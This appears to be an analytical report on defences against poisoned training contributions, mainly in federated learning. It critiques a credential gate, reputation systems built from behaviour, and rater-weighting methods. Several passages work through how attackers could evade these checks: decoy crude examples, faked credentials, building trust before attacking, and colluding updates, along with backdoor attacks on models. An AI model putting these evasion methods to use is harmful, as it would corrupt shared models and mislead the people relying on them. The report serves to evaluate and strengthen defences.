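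The harm from faked credentials depends on how many attackers succeed and how far they outrank honest contributors. The experiments didn't vary the two separately, so neither number is a general estimate of that harm.

### Would real credentials be accurate enough?

The largest gap in the evidence is that Zahn and colleagues didn't measure how well credentials correlate with true quality in any real group of contributors. They say they modelled scientific credentials, such as publications and institutional verification, as having a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with true quality, and they label a correlation of 0.7 "realistic".

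Research on scientific credibility gives reasons to doubt it. SCORE, a US-funded project with 865 researchers, tested claims from papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The project retested 164 papers with new data, all from established journals, and 49% replicated by the most common criterion, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, which combines the project's measures, compares repeatability with other possible indicators of credibility. The median size of the correlations was 0.08, and the largest was 0.55, just below the bottom of ANML's assumed range.

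Common markers of reputation do no better. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) used 45,144 articles and 190 replication attempts to test whether citations and journal prestige predict accurate statistics, strong evidence and replicable results. Both were weak and inconsistent predictors, and the relationship was sometimes negative. The paper also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two independent panels reviewed the same submissions. The experimenters estimated that 60% of decisions came from an arbitrary process, compared with 78% if the panels had decided purely at random. ANML's suggested verification score for a peer-reviewed publication is 0.80 to 0.90.

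These studies suggest that a correlation of 0.7 shouldn't be assumed without evidence. If it were 0.2, multiplication would have made 49% more errors than Krum on Wine. But the studies don't show that credentials are useless for weighting data. They mostly compare published papers with one another, so they can't show how much better reviewed data is than unreviewed data from strangers. A study can also reach a wrong conclusion from correctly recorded data.

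### Larger datasets and other attacks

Zahn and colleagues ran their three larger datasets only with moderately reliable credentials, so they didn't test faking on any dataset larger than Breast Cancer. The benefit of credentials varied widely between these larger datasets. On Digits, the blend had an error of 7.8%, compared with 28.3% for Krum. On Adult Census, which has 32,561 examples, the errors were 17.3% and 17.7%. There is no reason to expect the damage from faking to vary less.

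Percentages relative to Krum can also mislead when Krum works badly. On Digits, the error with no defence was 27.3%, slightly lower than Krum's. On Covertype, Krum was clearly worse than no defence, so if attackers faked their credentials there, the blend might beat Krum and still be worse than no defence.

The tests covered flipped labels and the joint attack's disguised gradients, but not backdoors, and all used small networks of one type. Zahn and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

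### What other teams have tested

No other team appears to have repeated the ANML experiments. The closest independent evidence concerns weights based on how much data a contributor has, which does not measure honesty. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight ways of combining updates, using medical data from networks of four to six hospitals or regions, and made each member the attacker in turn. In a dataset of skin images, one centre held 53.4% of the training data.

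A share that large gives one contributor complete control of a weighted median. To find the median, the server sorts the submitted values, adds up their weights starting from the lowest value, and picks the value at which the sum passes half the total weight. If one contributor holds more than half the weight, the chosen value is always theirs, so an attacker with that share can set the result of a rule meant to resist attackers.

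When a large contributor turns hostile, the model also loses its honest data. To separate this loss from the effect of the attack, Malkani trained the same models without the attacker. When the dominant skin-image centre attacked, accuracy fell 2.3 to 3.8 percentage points further than when it was absent under rules that counted every centre equally, and 16.1 to 25.1 points further under rules that depended on the weights.

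Trust weights could create the same kind of dominance. With ANML's suggested values, one established contributor with peer-reviewed data would hold 53% of the weight in a group with six self-attested newcomers.

Even weights based on data size often depend on unverified claims. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that contributors report the size of their own datasets and that the server can't check these reports. An attacker can therefore gain weight by claiming to have more data.

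Some evidence also comes from language models, which can learn to rely on trust labels in their input. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models claims to check, along with evidence whose sources carried labels such as high or low trust. Swapping the high and low labels while leaving the evidence unchanged altered 4–23% of the confident verdicts of Qwen3 models, and up to 50% of those of Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model. Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information", but some verdicts switched between supporting and refuting the claim.

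Further training could make this worse. In the main test, fine-tuning the larger Qwen3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, raised the share of altered verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0%, although the reward didn't depend on the trust labels. In the training data, the evidence refuted every claim with a low-trust source, so the model may have learned to use the label as a shortcut. Su and colleagues tried training on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. This reduced the problem in four of six tests on the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model but had no detectable effect on the larger one.

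## Can a learner detect that its trust signals are faked?

A trainer can check credentials by comparing them with a content signal. The trainer usually can't check them against the true quality of the data, because a trainer who knew that wouldn't need credentials. If contributors with high scores also send data that looks good, the scores are probably informative, but if their data looks bad, at least one of the two signals is wrong. Zahn and colleagues built this comparison into a gate, a rule that determines for each dataset whether ANML should use its trust signals.

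### How ANML's gate works

The gate takes the content score q, the verification score v and the reputation score r of every example, and then follows these steps:

1. Multiply v by r to get a single trust score, s, for each example.
2. Find the lowest s in the dataset. If it is above 0.35, give every example equal weight, train on all of them, and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the correlation between q and s across all examples.
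4. If the correlation is above 0.3, use the softmax blend of q and s.
5. If it is 0.3 or lower, ignore s and rank the examples by q alone, which is Krum.

Step 2 is stage one of the gate, and steps 3 to 5 are stage two, which tests for faking. Stage one exists because selection throws away good data when there are no attackers. On clean wine data, the gate had an error rate of 2.3% with stage one and 3.6% without it.

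The three invented contributors from the comparison of multiplication and blending illustrate stage two. C is honest and has an s of 0.20, which rules out stage one. B, the faker, has the lowest q but the highest s, and the correlation between q and s is −0.87. The gate therefore excludes the credentials, and a trainer who keeps the top two contributors drops B.

Zahn and colleagues tested the gate on the wine data with 30% attackers. They tried plain label flipping and a gradient-aligned attack, which changes each label to a class it is easily confused with and shifts the example's measurements towards the centre of that class. The joint attack combines the gradient-aligned attack with faked credentials.

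| Attack | No defence | Krum | Blend | Gate | Correlation of q and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 29.1% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.700 |
| Flipped labels, faked credentials | 29.1% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 9.3% | −0.175 |
| Aligned gradients | 26.1% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.675 |
| Aligned gradients, faked credentials | 26.1% | 9.0% | 15.4% | 9.0% | −0.022 |

The gate is a simple rule, but it tied for the lowest error in all four tests. It used the blend when the credentials were genuine and Krum when attackers had faked them. Under the joint attack, it fell back to Krum in all 30 trials.

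### Is the gate never worse than the best baseline?

Zahn and colleagues conclude that the gate "never underperforms the best available baseline", but they prove only that it matches equal weighting when every trust score is high and matches Krum when the correlation is low. Their proof cites the lines of the algorithm that do this and does not show that the gate picks the better baseline. The rest of this analysis, including the calculated examples, is by this report's author.

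On Covertype, the gate could do worse than no defence. If attackers faked their credentials well enough to bring the correlation below 0.3, the gate would fall back to Krum, which made more errors than equal weighting (34.1% against 29.3%). Zahn and colleagues describe ANML's better result on Covertype as a safety floor for cases where Krum fails, but that result depended on honest credentials, and the gate would stop using credentials when it fell back to Krum.

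The gate also performs worse than the ungated blend when credentials are moderately accurate. On the wine data, the gate's error was the same as Krum's when credentials had a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, 14% lower at 0.5 and 35% lower at 0.7. The blend's improvement on Krum was 8 to 11 percentage points larger at all three correlations. Zahn and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is conservative and discards useful information. Losing that information may be a reasonable trade for protection against faking.

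### When every score is high

A more serious problem is that stage one treats uniformly high trust scores as evidence that there are no attackers, and ignores q. If every bad contributor has obtained a good score and the honest ones have good scores too, the gate weights everyone equally and drops no data. With 30% wrong labels on the wine data, the error would be about 25%, compared with about 12% for Krum alone.

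The threshold of 0.35 is low enough for this to happen, because successful attackers in the gaming scenario have an s of at least 0.39. Stage one didn't apply in that scenario because other contributors, including the unsuccessful attackers, had low scores.

A network of hospitals might admit only established members with verified affiliations. The lowest scores ANML suggests for such a member are 0.60 for verification and 0.70 for reputation, which give an s of 0.42. Stage one would apply every time, so the network would train with no defence. An attacker who took over a member's account would inherit its score and wouldn't have to fake anything.

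In an open system, stage one would hardly ever apply, even if all the data were clean. A newcomer who vouches for their own data has an s of at most 0.15, and a single such example switches the gate to stage two. Stage one did apply in all of Zahn and colleagues' trials without attackers, so every simulated honest contributor in those trials must have scored above 0.35. Real pools of volunteers would probably include some who score lower.

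### What the correlation measures

Stage two relies on the correlation between q and s, but the trainer wants to know how s relates to quality. Suppose q and s are independent given quality, which means that a high q doesn't make a high s more likely among good examples or among bad ones. Any correlation across the whole dataset then comes from the difference between good and bad data.

Let b be the share of bad data, as before. Let Δq be the average q of good examples minus the average q of bad ones, and let Δs be the same difference for s, the signal gap. The average q of good examples is then b × Δq above the overall average, and that of bad examples is (1 − b) × Δq below it. The same is true of s. The covariance is the average product of these deviations:

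cov(q, s) = (1 − b) × bΔq × bΔs + b × (1 − b)Δq × (1 − b)Δs

Both terms contain b(1 − b)ΔqΔs, and the remaining factors, b and 1 − b, add up to 1. So

**cov(q, s) = b(1 − b) × Δq × Δs**

*Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions* (Ahsen, Vogel and Stolovitzky, 2018) proves this formula for classifiers that rank examples. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) had already proved an equivalent one for yes-or-no classifiers. Both results apply to any two scores that meet the independence condition, though neither paper is about trust signals.

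Dividing by the spread of each score shows that the correlation between q and s equals the product of their correlations with quality. If q has a correlation of 0.6 with quality, s needs one above 0.5 to pass the gate's threshold of 0.3. If s has a correlation of only 0.3 with quality, the product can't exceed 0.3 however good q is. This would explain why the gate gained nothing over Krum at that level even though the blend did. The measured correlation also varies by chance. With 125 training examples, roughly 70% of the wine dataset, its standard error near the threshold is about 0.08, so the gate's choice could differ from one trial to the next.

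### Two wrong signals can agree

The formula multiplies the two gaps, so reversing the sign of both doesn't change the result. Suppose 30% of the data is bad, the gaps are 0.2 for q and 0.3 for s, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.1 within both the good and bad groups. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0126, and the correlation is about 0.55. If the gaps are −0.2 and −0.3 instead, bad data scores higher on both signals, but the correlation is still about 0.55.

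The table shows what the gate would do with each combination of signs. The values in the last column hold if scores within each group follow a normal distribution and the trainer keeps the top 70%.

| Gap in q | Gap in s | Correlation | Gate's choice | Bad share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | Blend | 2–3% |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.55 | Blend | 43% |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.55 | Krum | 10% |
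| −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.55 | Krum | 42% |

A correlation of 0.55 can therefore mean that the data is nearly clean or that selection has made it much worse. A negative correlation shows that the signals conflict, but not which one is wrong. When they conflict, the gate always relies on q, which was right in the credential-faking test because q still worked, but would be wrong if attackers had manipulated q instead.

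An inverted q is harder to produce than an inverted s, but it is possible. Krum gives better scores to gradients with close neighbours, so an attacker could submit many nearly identical poisoned examples. If the copies outnumber the neighbours Krum counts, each copy will have tiny distances and an excellent score. Honest examples from unusual sources can also have a low q, as with the clinic that has unusual patients.

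The independence assumption can also fail, and the correlation may then be high for reasons unrelated to attackers. In Zahn and colleagues' test with novices and experts, Krum favoured the experts, so q and s were probably related among honest contributors. That relationship adds to the correlation across the dataset and could keep the gate open when attackers' credentials would otherwise have closed it.

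### The joint attack did not fool Krum

Zahn and colleagues designed the joint attack to defeat the gate by giving attackers good credentials and making their poisoned data look normal to Krum. They say the gate succeeded because an attacker can't align gradients, fake credentials and preserve the correlation all at once. But their results suggest that the gradient alignment hardly worked.

Krum's error was 9.3% against plain label flipping and 9.0% against aligned gradients. If alignment had hidden the bad examples, Krum would have kept many more of them, and its error would have risen towards the 26.1% of equal weighting. With honest credentials, alignment also lowered the correlation between q and s only from 0.700 to 0.675. By the covariance formula, the correlation would have fallen close to zero if q could no longer separate good from bad data.

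The joint attack did less harm than credential faking alone, with the blend's error at 15.4% rather than 20.5%. So the test shows that the gate handles faked credentials when the content signal still works, but it doesn't cover a fooled content signal. If q carried no information, the correlation would fall to about zero and the gate would correctly reject the credentials, but the Krum ranking it fell back to would be no better than choosing examples at random.

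### Fakers can hide behind crude attackers

An attacker can pass the gate by disguising only some of the poison. Suppose a dataset has 70 honest examples with an average q of 0.8 and an average s of 0.5. Another 20 examples are crude poison, with an average q of 0.3 and an average s of 0.1. The last 10 are disguised poison, with the same average q as the honest examples and a faked s averaging 0.8. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.1, the correlation between q and s is 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.700 in the test with honest credentials.

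The crude examples produce most of this correlation because they are low on both signals. The gate therefore uses the blend, which ranks the disguised examples first. Keeping the top 70 examples selects 10 bad ones, or 14.3%. Under q alone, the disguised and honest examples are tied, so the bad share is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. The difference is small at this cut-off, but if the trainer kept only the top 30, the bad share would be about 33% under the blend and still 12.5% under q alone.

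An attacker could submit a few crude, obviously bad examples from worthless accounts as decoys to make the trust scores look accurate. The next table keeps the 70 honest examples and changes how many of the 30 bad ones are disguised. The shares assume that every example has its group's average scores. Including the spread within each group changes the shares by less than one percentage point.

| Disguised | Crude | Correlation of q and s | Gate's choice | Bad share, blend | Bad share, q alone |
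|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.71 | Blend | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.56 | Blend | 28.6% | 22.2% |
| 25 | 5 | 0.40 | Blend | 35.7% | 26.3% |
| 28 | 2 | 0.22 | Krum | 40.0% | 28.6% |

With only five decoys, the gate still accepts the credentials, and the selected data is worse than the 30% that equal weighting would give. This is a counterexample to the claim that the gate is never worse than the best baseline. This case favours the attacker because it assumes that q can't distinguish poison from honest data at all. Subtle label errors might be nearly as hard to distinguish, though they may also do less damage per example.

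A higher threshold would catch the case with five decoys but would also reject more honest credentials. A threshold of 0.6, for example, would reject credentials that have a 0.8 correlation with quality unless q's correlation with quality was above 0.75. A trainer could instead check whether q and s still correlate among the examples the blend would keep. In the first row of the table they wouldn't, because the honest and disguised examples have the same average q. But a low correlation there wouldn't prove faking, since honest data also varies little in q once the obvious errors are gone.

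### How much can agreement reveal?

Statisticians have worked on the same problem since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene set out to estimate how often different observers make mistakes in recording facts about patients when the true facts are unknown (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*). In their model, every case has a hidden true answer, and each observer has a fixed probability of giving any particular answer for each possible true one. The key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that observers' answers are independent given the true answer.

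The procedure alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each observer's error rates, much as crowdsourcing platforms repeatedly re-weight their workers. The result can depend on the starting guess, which is often the majority vote. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that in 1979 nobody understood when the data were sufficient to determine the error rates. Later work proved that they are sufficient under certain conditions.

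One condition for detecting faked signals is having enough signals. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains this by counting frequencies and unknowns. Two yes-or-no tests on one population have four possible result patterns, which give three independent frequencies. But there are five unknowns: how common the disease is, and each test's error rate among sick and among healthy subjects. Three tests give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Two tests can also be enough if they are used on two populations with different disease rates. Any dependence between the tests adds another unknown.

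ANML's gate uses two signals, q and s, and the trainer has one dataset. If each signal were either high or low, the trainer would have to estimate five unknowns from three independent frequencies. Splitting the data into two pools with different shares of bad examples might help, but only if faking succeeded equally often in both, and an attacker has no reason to ensure that.

With three independent signals, the calculation is short. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use it to estimate the accuracy of sources that label data automatically. Take three labellers who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Subtracting 0.5 and doubling puts their accuracies on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), giving 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For any two labellers, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of these numbers.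 The trainer can observe all three products: 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The first labeller's accuracy follows from them:

√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

But labellers who are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time produce the same three products, because the minus signs cancel in each pair. Fu and colleagues can recover how far each source's accuracy is from chance this way, but not whether it is above or below, so they assume that the sources are better than random on average. Ahsen and colleagues assume that most of their classifiers are better than random.

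Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, calls the reversed answer a "mirror solution". Kadane analysed the results of four chlamydia tests given to the same patients. The results fit equally well whether the tests are mostly right, or mostly wrong and nearly everyone who tests negative is infected. Kadane chose the first explanation and described the choice as purely a matter of prior belief. The choice is easy in medicine because people designed the tests to detect the disease. A trainer has less reason to trust credentials that attackers are trying to fake.

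Knowing that most of the data is good would help a trainer tell whether both signals are right or both are inverted. In the mirror solution, the infected and healthy groups swap, so the rare condition becomes the common one. Every row in the table of gaps has 30% bad data, so the smaller group scores low on both signals when they are right and high on both when they are inverted. A correlation doesn't capture this difference, but a more detailed model could use it. The trainer would still have to be sure that the small high-scoring group wasn't made up of genuine experts.

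Separating v and r again to get three signals wouldn't solve the problem either. If the same attackers fake both credentials, v and r agree with each other and disagree with q. Either q is right and the credentials are inverted, or the credentials are right and q is inverted. A learner that assumes most signals are right would choose the second explanation and trust the fakes. The fit wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a model with three unknowns can match three correlations exactly.

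Collusion is easier to detect when there are more signals. Parisi and colleagues show that a group of classifiers working towards its own set of answers adds a second pattern to the covariances, besides the one honest classifiers produce. In simulations with 100 classifiers, their method was still almost perfect when 20% colluded on answers unrelated to the truth, while majority voting did clearly worse, but every method failed once the colluding group was large enough.

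Dawid and Skene's model can also do well against a few hostile annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, with three labels per item. The model recovered 88.2% of the true labels, while majority voting and a reliability-weighted vote each recovered 81.2%. Without the adversarial annotators, the model's lead shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Part of its advantage presumably comes from annotators who are wrong so often that their answers are informative once the model has identified them. However, ten of the twelve annotators were not hostile, so the model had an honest majority from the start.

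These methods need several contributors to answer the same questions. Crowdsourcing platforms can arrange that by paying for repeated labels, but in a federated network each hospital's patient data is labelled only by that hospital. The methods also assume that each question has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's model to people's judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe, where disagreement can be legitimate. The model treated annotators in the minority as incompetent and shifted its estimates towards "unsafe". A trainer who used agreement to detect fakers could penalise honest contributors in the same way.

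## Is reputation safer when it is computed from behaviour?

A trainer who doesn't trust imported credentials can compute reputations from what contributors send, so attackers gain nothing by buying stars or a badge. But the trainer still needs a way to judge each contribution, usually a filter such as Krum, and the filter's mistakes carry over into the reputations. A reputation based only on the filter's past decisions also provides no independent check on the filter, unlike the credentials in ANML, which can conflict with its content signal.

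### How trust feeds on itself

Most of these systems run in a loop:

1. The filter accepts or rejects a contribution.
2. Acceptance raises the contributor's reputation, and rejection lowers it.
3. A higher reputation gives the contributor more influence on the shared model, or on the average against which the filter compares everyone.
4. In the next round, the filter judges contributions against a model or average that the contributor has helped to shape.

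The loop is useful when the filter is right more often than not, because weak evidence adds up over many rounds. If a filter accepts 70% of honest updates and 40% of hostile ones, then after 50 rounds an honest contributor will have passed about 35 times and a hostile one about 20 times. Chance alone would seldom erase that difference. But if the attacker finds a kind of update that passes more often than honest ones do, the record will build up in the attacker's favour.

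### R2CFL and AutoDFL

R2CFL, which Bouchiha and Blanc propose in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (August 2026), makes this loop explicit. Every worker starts with a reputation of 0.5. In each round, the server replaces each update with a weighted average of itself and its nearest neighbours, which dampens isolated oddities. The weights are equal at first and gradually come to depend partly on reputation. MultiKrum then chooses which of the mixed updates to accept. Each worker gets a score for the round, based on whether its update passed and how close it was to the others, and the server calculates

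**new reputation = β × old reputation + (1 − β) × score for the round.**

Suppose a hostile worker with a reputation of 0.9 shares a neighbourhood with three honest workers at 0.6. If reputation determines half of the mixing weight, the hostile update makes up 29% of the mixture instead of 25%. The mixing pulls the honest updates slightly towards the hostile one, so the hostile update looks less isolated when MultiKrum measures the distances between updates.

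The memory factor β starts at 0.95, so a single round has little effect on reputation, but β falls as reputation gains influence. At the recommended settings, β should end at about 0.475, when the latest round counts for more than all earlier rounds combined. This prevents attackers from relying on a long record of good behaviour, but it also lets them recover quickly after being caught. A separate long-term reputation carries over from one training task to the next.

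Bouchiha and Blanc tested the system with 20 workers, six of them hostile, on three image datasets. Two of the three attacks, Neurotoxin and A3FL, plant backdoors and were active only between rounds 60 and 80. The third, OMP, is designed to ruin the model and was active throughout training. The rival systems included AutoDFL, which ranks updates by how much they improve the model's accuracy and reduce its loss. The table shows the share of updates that each system rejected on a traffic-sign dataset.

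| Attack | Workers' data | AutoDFL, hostile | AutoDFL, honest | R2CFL, hostile | R2CFL, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | Similar | 18.3% | 30.8% | 96.0% | 22.9% |
| Neurotoxin | Uneven | 38.9% | 29.4% | 96.0% | 22.9% |
| A3FL | Similar | 49.2% | 28.7% | 96.0% | 22.9% |
| A3FL | Uneven | 53.2% | 28.4% | 96.0% | 22.9% |
| OMP | Similar | 85.2% | 6.4% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| OMP | Uneven | 94.0% | 2.6% | 99.0% | 0.1% |

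AutoDFL is good at catching updates that damage the model, but an update can improve accuracy and still carry a backdoor. On two of the datasets tested, AutoDFL caught 86–98% of the backdoor updates when workers had similar data, but only about half when the data was uneven.

In the first row, AutoDFL rejected honest updates more often than hostile ones. It keeps a fixed number of updates per round, so each hostile update it accepts displaces an honest one. Reputation scores based only on those decisions would have ranked the attackers above the honest workers.

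The published reputations don't show this. Under A3FL on the traffic signs, AutoDFL's hostile workers ended at about 0.4 and its honest ones at 0.77, compared with 0.08 and 0.79 for R2CFL when workers had similar data. The gap was smaller under AutoDFL, but honest workers still ended with higher reputations. According to the text, hostile reputations rose to about 0.85 under AutoDFL, but the highest in the results table is 0.42, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

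These reputations are also simulated. Bouchiha and Blanc drew acceptances and rejections at random, using each defence's average detection rates. They report the results only for A3FL, not for the Neurotoxin case in which AutoDFL did worst. The simulation leaves out the trust a hostile worker would have earned during 60 rounds of good behaviour before the attack.

Honest workers seem to have had an advantage in the simulation too. Under DeepSight, a defence that rejected nobody in any of the tests, honest workers still had a reputation of 0.97 and hostile ones 0.76. That difference must come from the other part of the score, closeness to the other updates. The reported values fit a simple sum in which reputation is 0.7 times the acceptance rate, plus about 0.27 for honest workers and 0.06 for hostile ones. In the Neurotoxin case, hostile workers had a higher acceptance rate than honest ones,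 0.82 against 0.69, but the sum would still give them a lower reputation, 0.63 against 0.75.

R2CFL did far better than AutoDFL, but probably mostly because of its filter. The same neighbour-mixing filter without reputation caught almost exactly as many hostile updates. On a dataset of clothing images, delaying the A3FL attack from the start of training to round 30 or 60 didn't help the attacker against R2CFL, but it didn't help against two defences that kept no reputations either. When Bouchiha and Blanc let reputation determine all of the mixing weight instead of half, detection on the traffic signs fell from 97% to 92%. That is a small effect in one setting, but it is what one would expect if the loop were helping attackers.

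### Attackers who wait or alternate

A reputation system should have its biggest advantage over a memoryless filter when attackers misbehave only some of the time. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers who were honest in 70% of rounds and hostile in 30%. FLARE scores each client on whether its updates keep pointing in the same direction, how far they are from other clients' updates, and how regularly the client takes part. A round that looks benign adds 0.05 to the client's reputation, and a suspicious one subtracts 0.15.

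With those steps, a client's reputation stays level on average if a quarter of its rounds look suspicious. The simulated attackers were just above that limit, so they would lose an average of 0.01 reputation per round if the server caught every hostile round. Under the same conditions, an attacker who was hostile in 20% of rounds would gain 0.01 per round. If the server caught only half of the hostile rounds, an attacker could be hostile half the time without losing reputation. It is unclear how much these steps mattered in the experiments, because the published pseudocode recalculates each participating client's reputation from the three scores, which would overwrite the changes the steps made.

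The table shows the trained model's accuracy on three sets of images, each with ten classes, when 20% of clients were hostile.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Alternating | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Alternating, FLARE without reputation decay | 84.7% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| ALIE | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

FLARE handled the alternating attackers as well as constant label flippers. Removing reputation decay lowered its performance by 5 to 8 percentage points against alternating attackers and 2 to 5 points against label flippers, which suggests memory helps against attackers who change their behaviour.

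Memory is much less useful against ALIE, in which colluding attackers estimate the average and spread of honest updates and keep their own within the normal range. Their updates look acceptable in every round, so the attackers keep earning trust. Under this attack, the model trained with FLARE is right only 29% of the time, which makes it of little use, although Younesi and colleagues emphasise that FLARE detects ALIE better than its rivals do.

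*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) acknowledges that a strategic attacker could build trust and then attack selectively, but describes no test of this. The method multiplies a client's reputation by a score for how close its current update is to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. An alternating attacker who sends crude updates would therefore lose all influence in the rounds when they attack, however good their reputation, but one who sends subtle updates would keep full influence and a good reputation.

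In a test on network traffic, the full method reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 84.8% without reputation and 78.5% with reputation alone. This is reasonable evidence for combining reputation with the rest of the method, but the set-up is odd because 70% of the clients were hostile, and a coordinated majority of that size could move the geometric median anywhere. Presumably the hostile clients, which used several kinds of attack, were further from one another than the honest ones were. The paper also calls its advantage over all nine rival methods statistically significant, although six of the nine p-values it lists are above 0.05.

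Waiting can also help an attacker because everyone's updates shrink and become harder to tell apart as a model nears the end of training. In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier with ten clients, two of which labelled dogs as cats. In rounds 21 to 50, the attack succeeded 42% of the time against MultiKrum, not much less than the 47% without any defence. An attacker who waited until these later rounds would face a weaker filter and would already have built up trust. In Secure-CHG, 90% of a client's trust carries over from each round to the next, so even if the attacker earned no more, that trust would take about seven rounds to halve.

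Che and colleagues also tested a version of their system in which trust depended only on each client's estimated contribution to training, with no filter in the early rounds. The attack succeeded 67% of the time, and the model recognised almost no dogs. Che and colleagues attribute this to the attackers gaining high contribution scores early on. Adding an early filter lowered the success rate to 19%. Unlike AutoDFL's reputations, these results come from actual training runs, and they show that trust computed from behaviour can be worse than no defence. The full system still has a weakness, because the contribution score uses a loss figure that clients report themselves, and a hostile client could lie about it.

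### Learning whom to trust from 45 million ratings

The largest test of reputation from behaviour concerns ratings, not model updates. Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its algorithm estimates each rater's ideology but otherwise gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose learning a separate influence for each rater:

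**rating = overall average + rater's leniency + influence × note quality + ideological match + noise**

Nobody knows the true quality of the notes, so the method must estimate quality and influence together. It starts by giving all raters equal influence and estimates everything else. It then subtracts the average, the leniency and the ideological match from each rating, and checks how closely each rater's remainders follow the notes' estimated quality. A rater's influence is about 1 if the remainders rise and fall fully in line with quality, and falls towards 0 if they are unrelated to it. The method re-estimates the notes with the new influences and repeats the process five times.

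Removing ideology matters a lot. Goyal and colleagues found that the simpler approach of trusting the raters whose ratings the model predicts best gives the most weight to the most ideological raters, because they are very predictable. A trainer who rewards consistency could make the same mistake.

The data were 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The learned influences were moderate, ranging from 0.48 at the 1st percentile to 1.45 at the 99th. For raters with at least 500 ratings, estimates from two random halves of their ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so the method measures something stable. For raters with 20 to 50 ratings, the correlation was only 0.33.

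The new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the existing one to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the method's own estimate a few days later, so a method that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also do well. To check for this, Goyal and colleagues generated artificial ratings for notes of known quality. When 30% of raters ignored quality, the new method's error was about a quarter lower than the existing one's.

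They also simulated attacks on the real data. In one, they replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 active raters with partisan votes, random votes or constant approval. The method gave these attackers an average influence of 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 1.0 or more for the other raters, even when the attackers made up more than half of the active raters. Random and constant ratings don't agree on which notes are good, so they add noise rather than create a rival standard of quality.

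Coordinated attacks were harder to resist. Goyal and colleagues formed 100 groups of established raters with similar ideology and had each group give the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The new method reduced the movement in the targeted notes' scores, compared with the existing algorithm, by 8% for groups of 10, 39% for groups of 40 and 31% for groups of 80. The attackers had earned their influence through real past ratings, so this is a partial test of what happens when trusted raters turn hostile.

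Goyal and colleagues warn that an attacker could rate honestly on many notes to gain influence and then misuse it on a few targets. Their formula implies that the attacker would lose very little influence by doing this. If all the notes are equally far from average quality, a rater who is honest on 500 and gives exactly opposite ratings on 10 has an influence of about (500 − 10) / (500 + 10), or 0.96. With only 50 honest ratings, the influence would be about 0.67. The most active raters can therefore give the most dishonest ratings without losing much influence. Goyal and colleagues suggest giving recent ratings more weight, but they have not tested it.

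### Proof of Quality

Some networks pay independent operators to answer users' questions with language models. Proving that each operator did the work correctly would take too much computation at scale. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) explains that *Proof of Quality* replaces that proof with scores from other participants, called evaluators. The combined scores determine which answers count as good and who gets paid.

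Evaluators can cheat too, so *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) adds a trust weight for each of them, which changes according to how far their scores are from the consensus. With scores from 0 to 10, the rule is

**new weight = old weight × (1 + λ × (0.5 − distance from consensus / 10)),**

where λ sets the speed of change, and fixed limits keep the weight within a range. An evaluator loses weight only if its score is more than 5 points from the consensus, which is half the entire scale. Everyone else gains.

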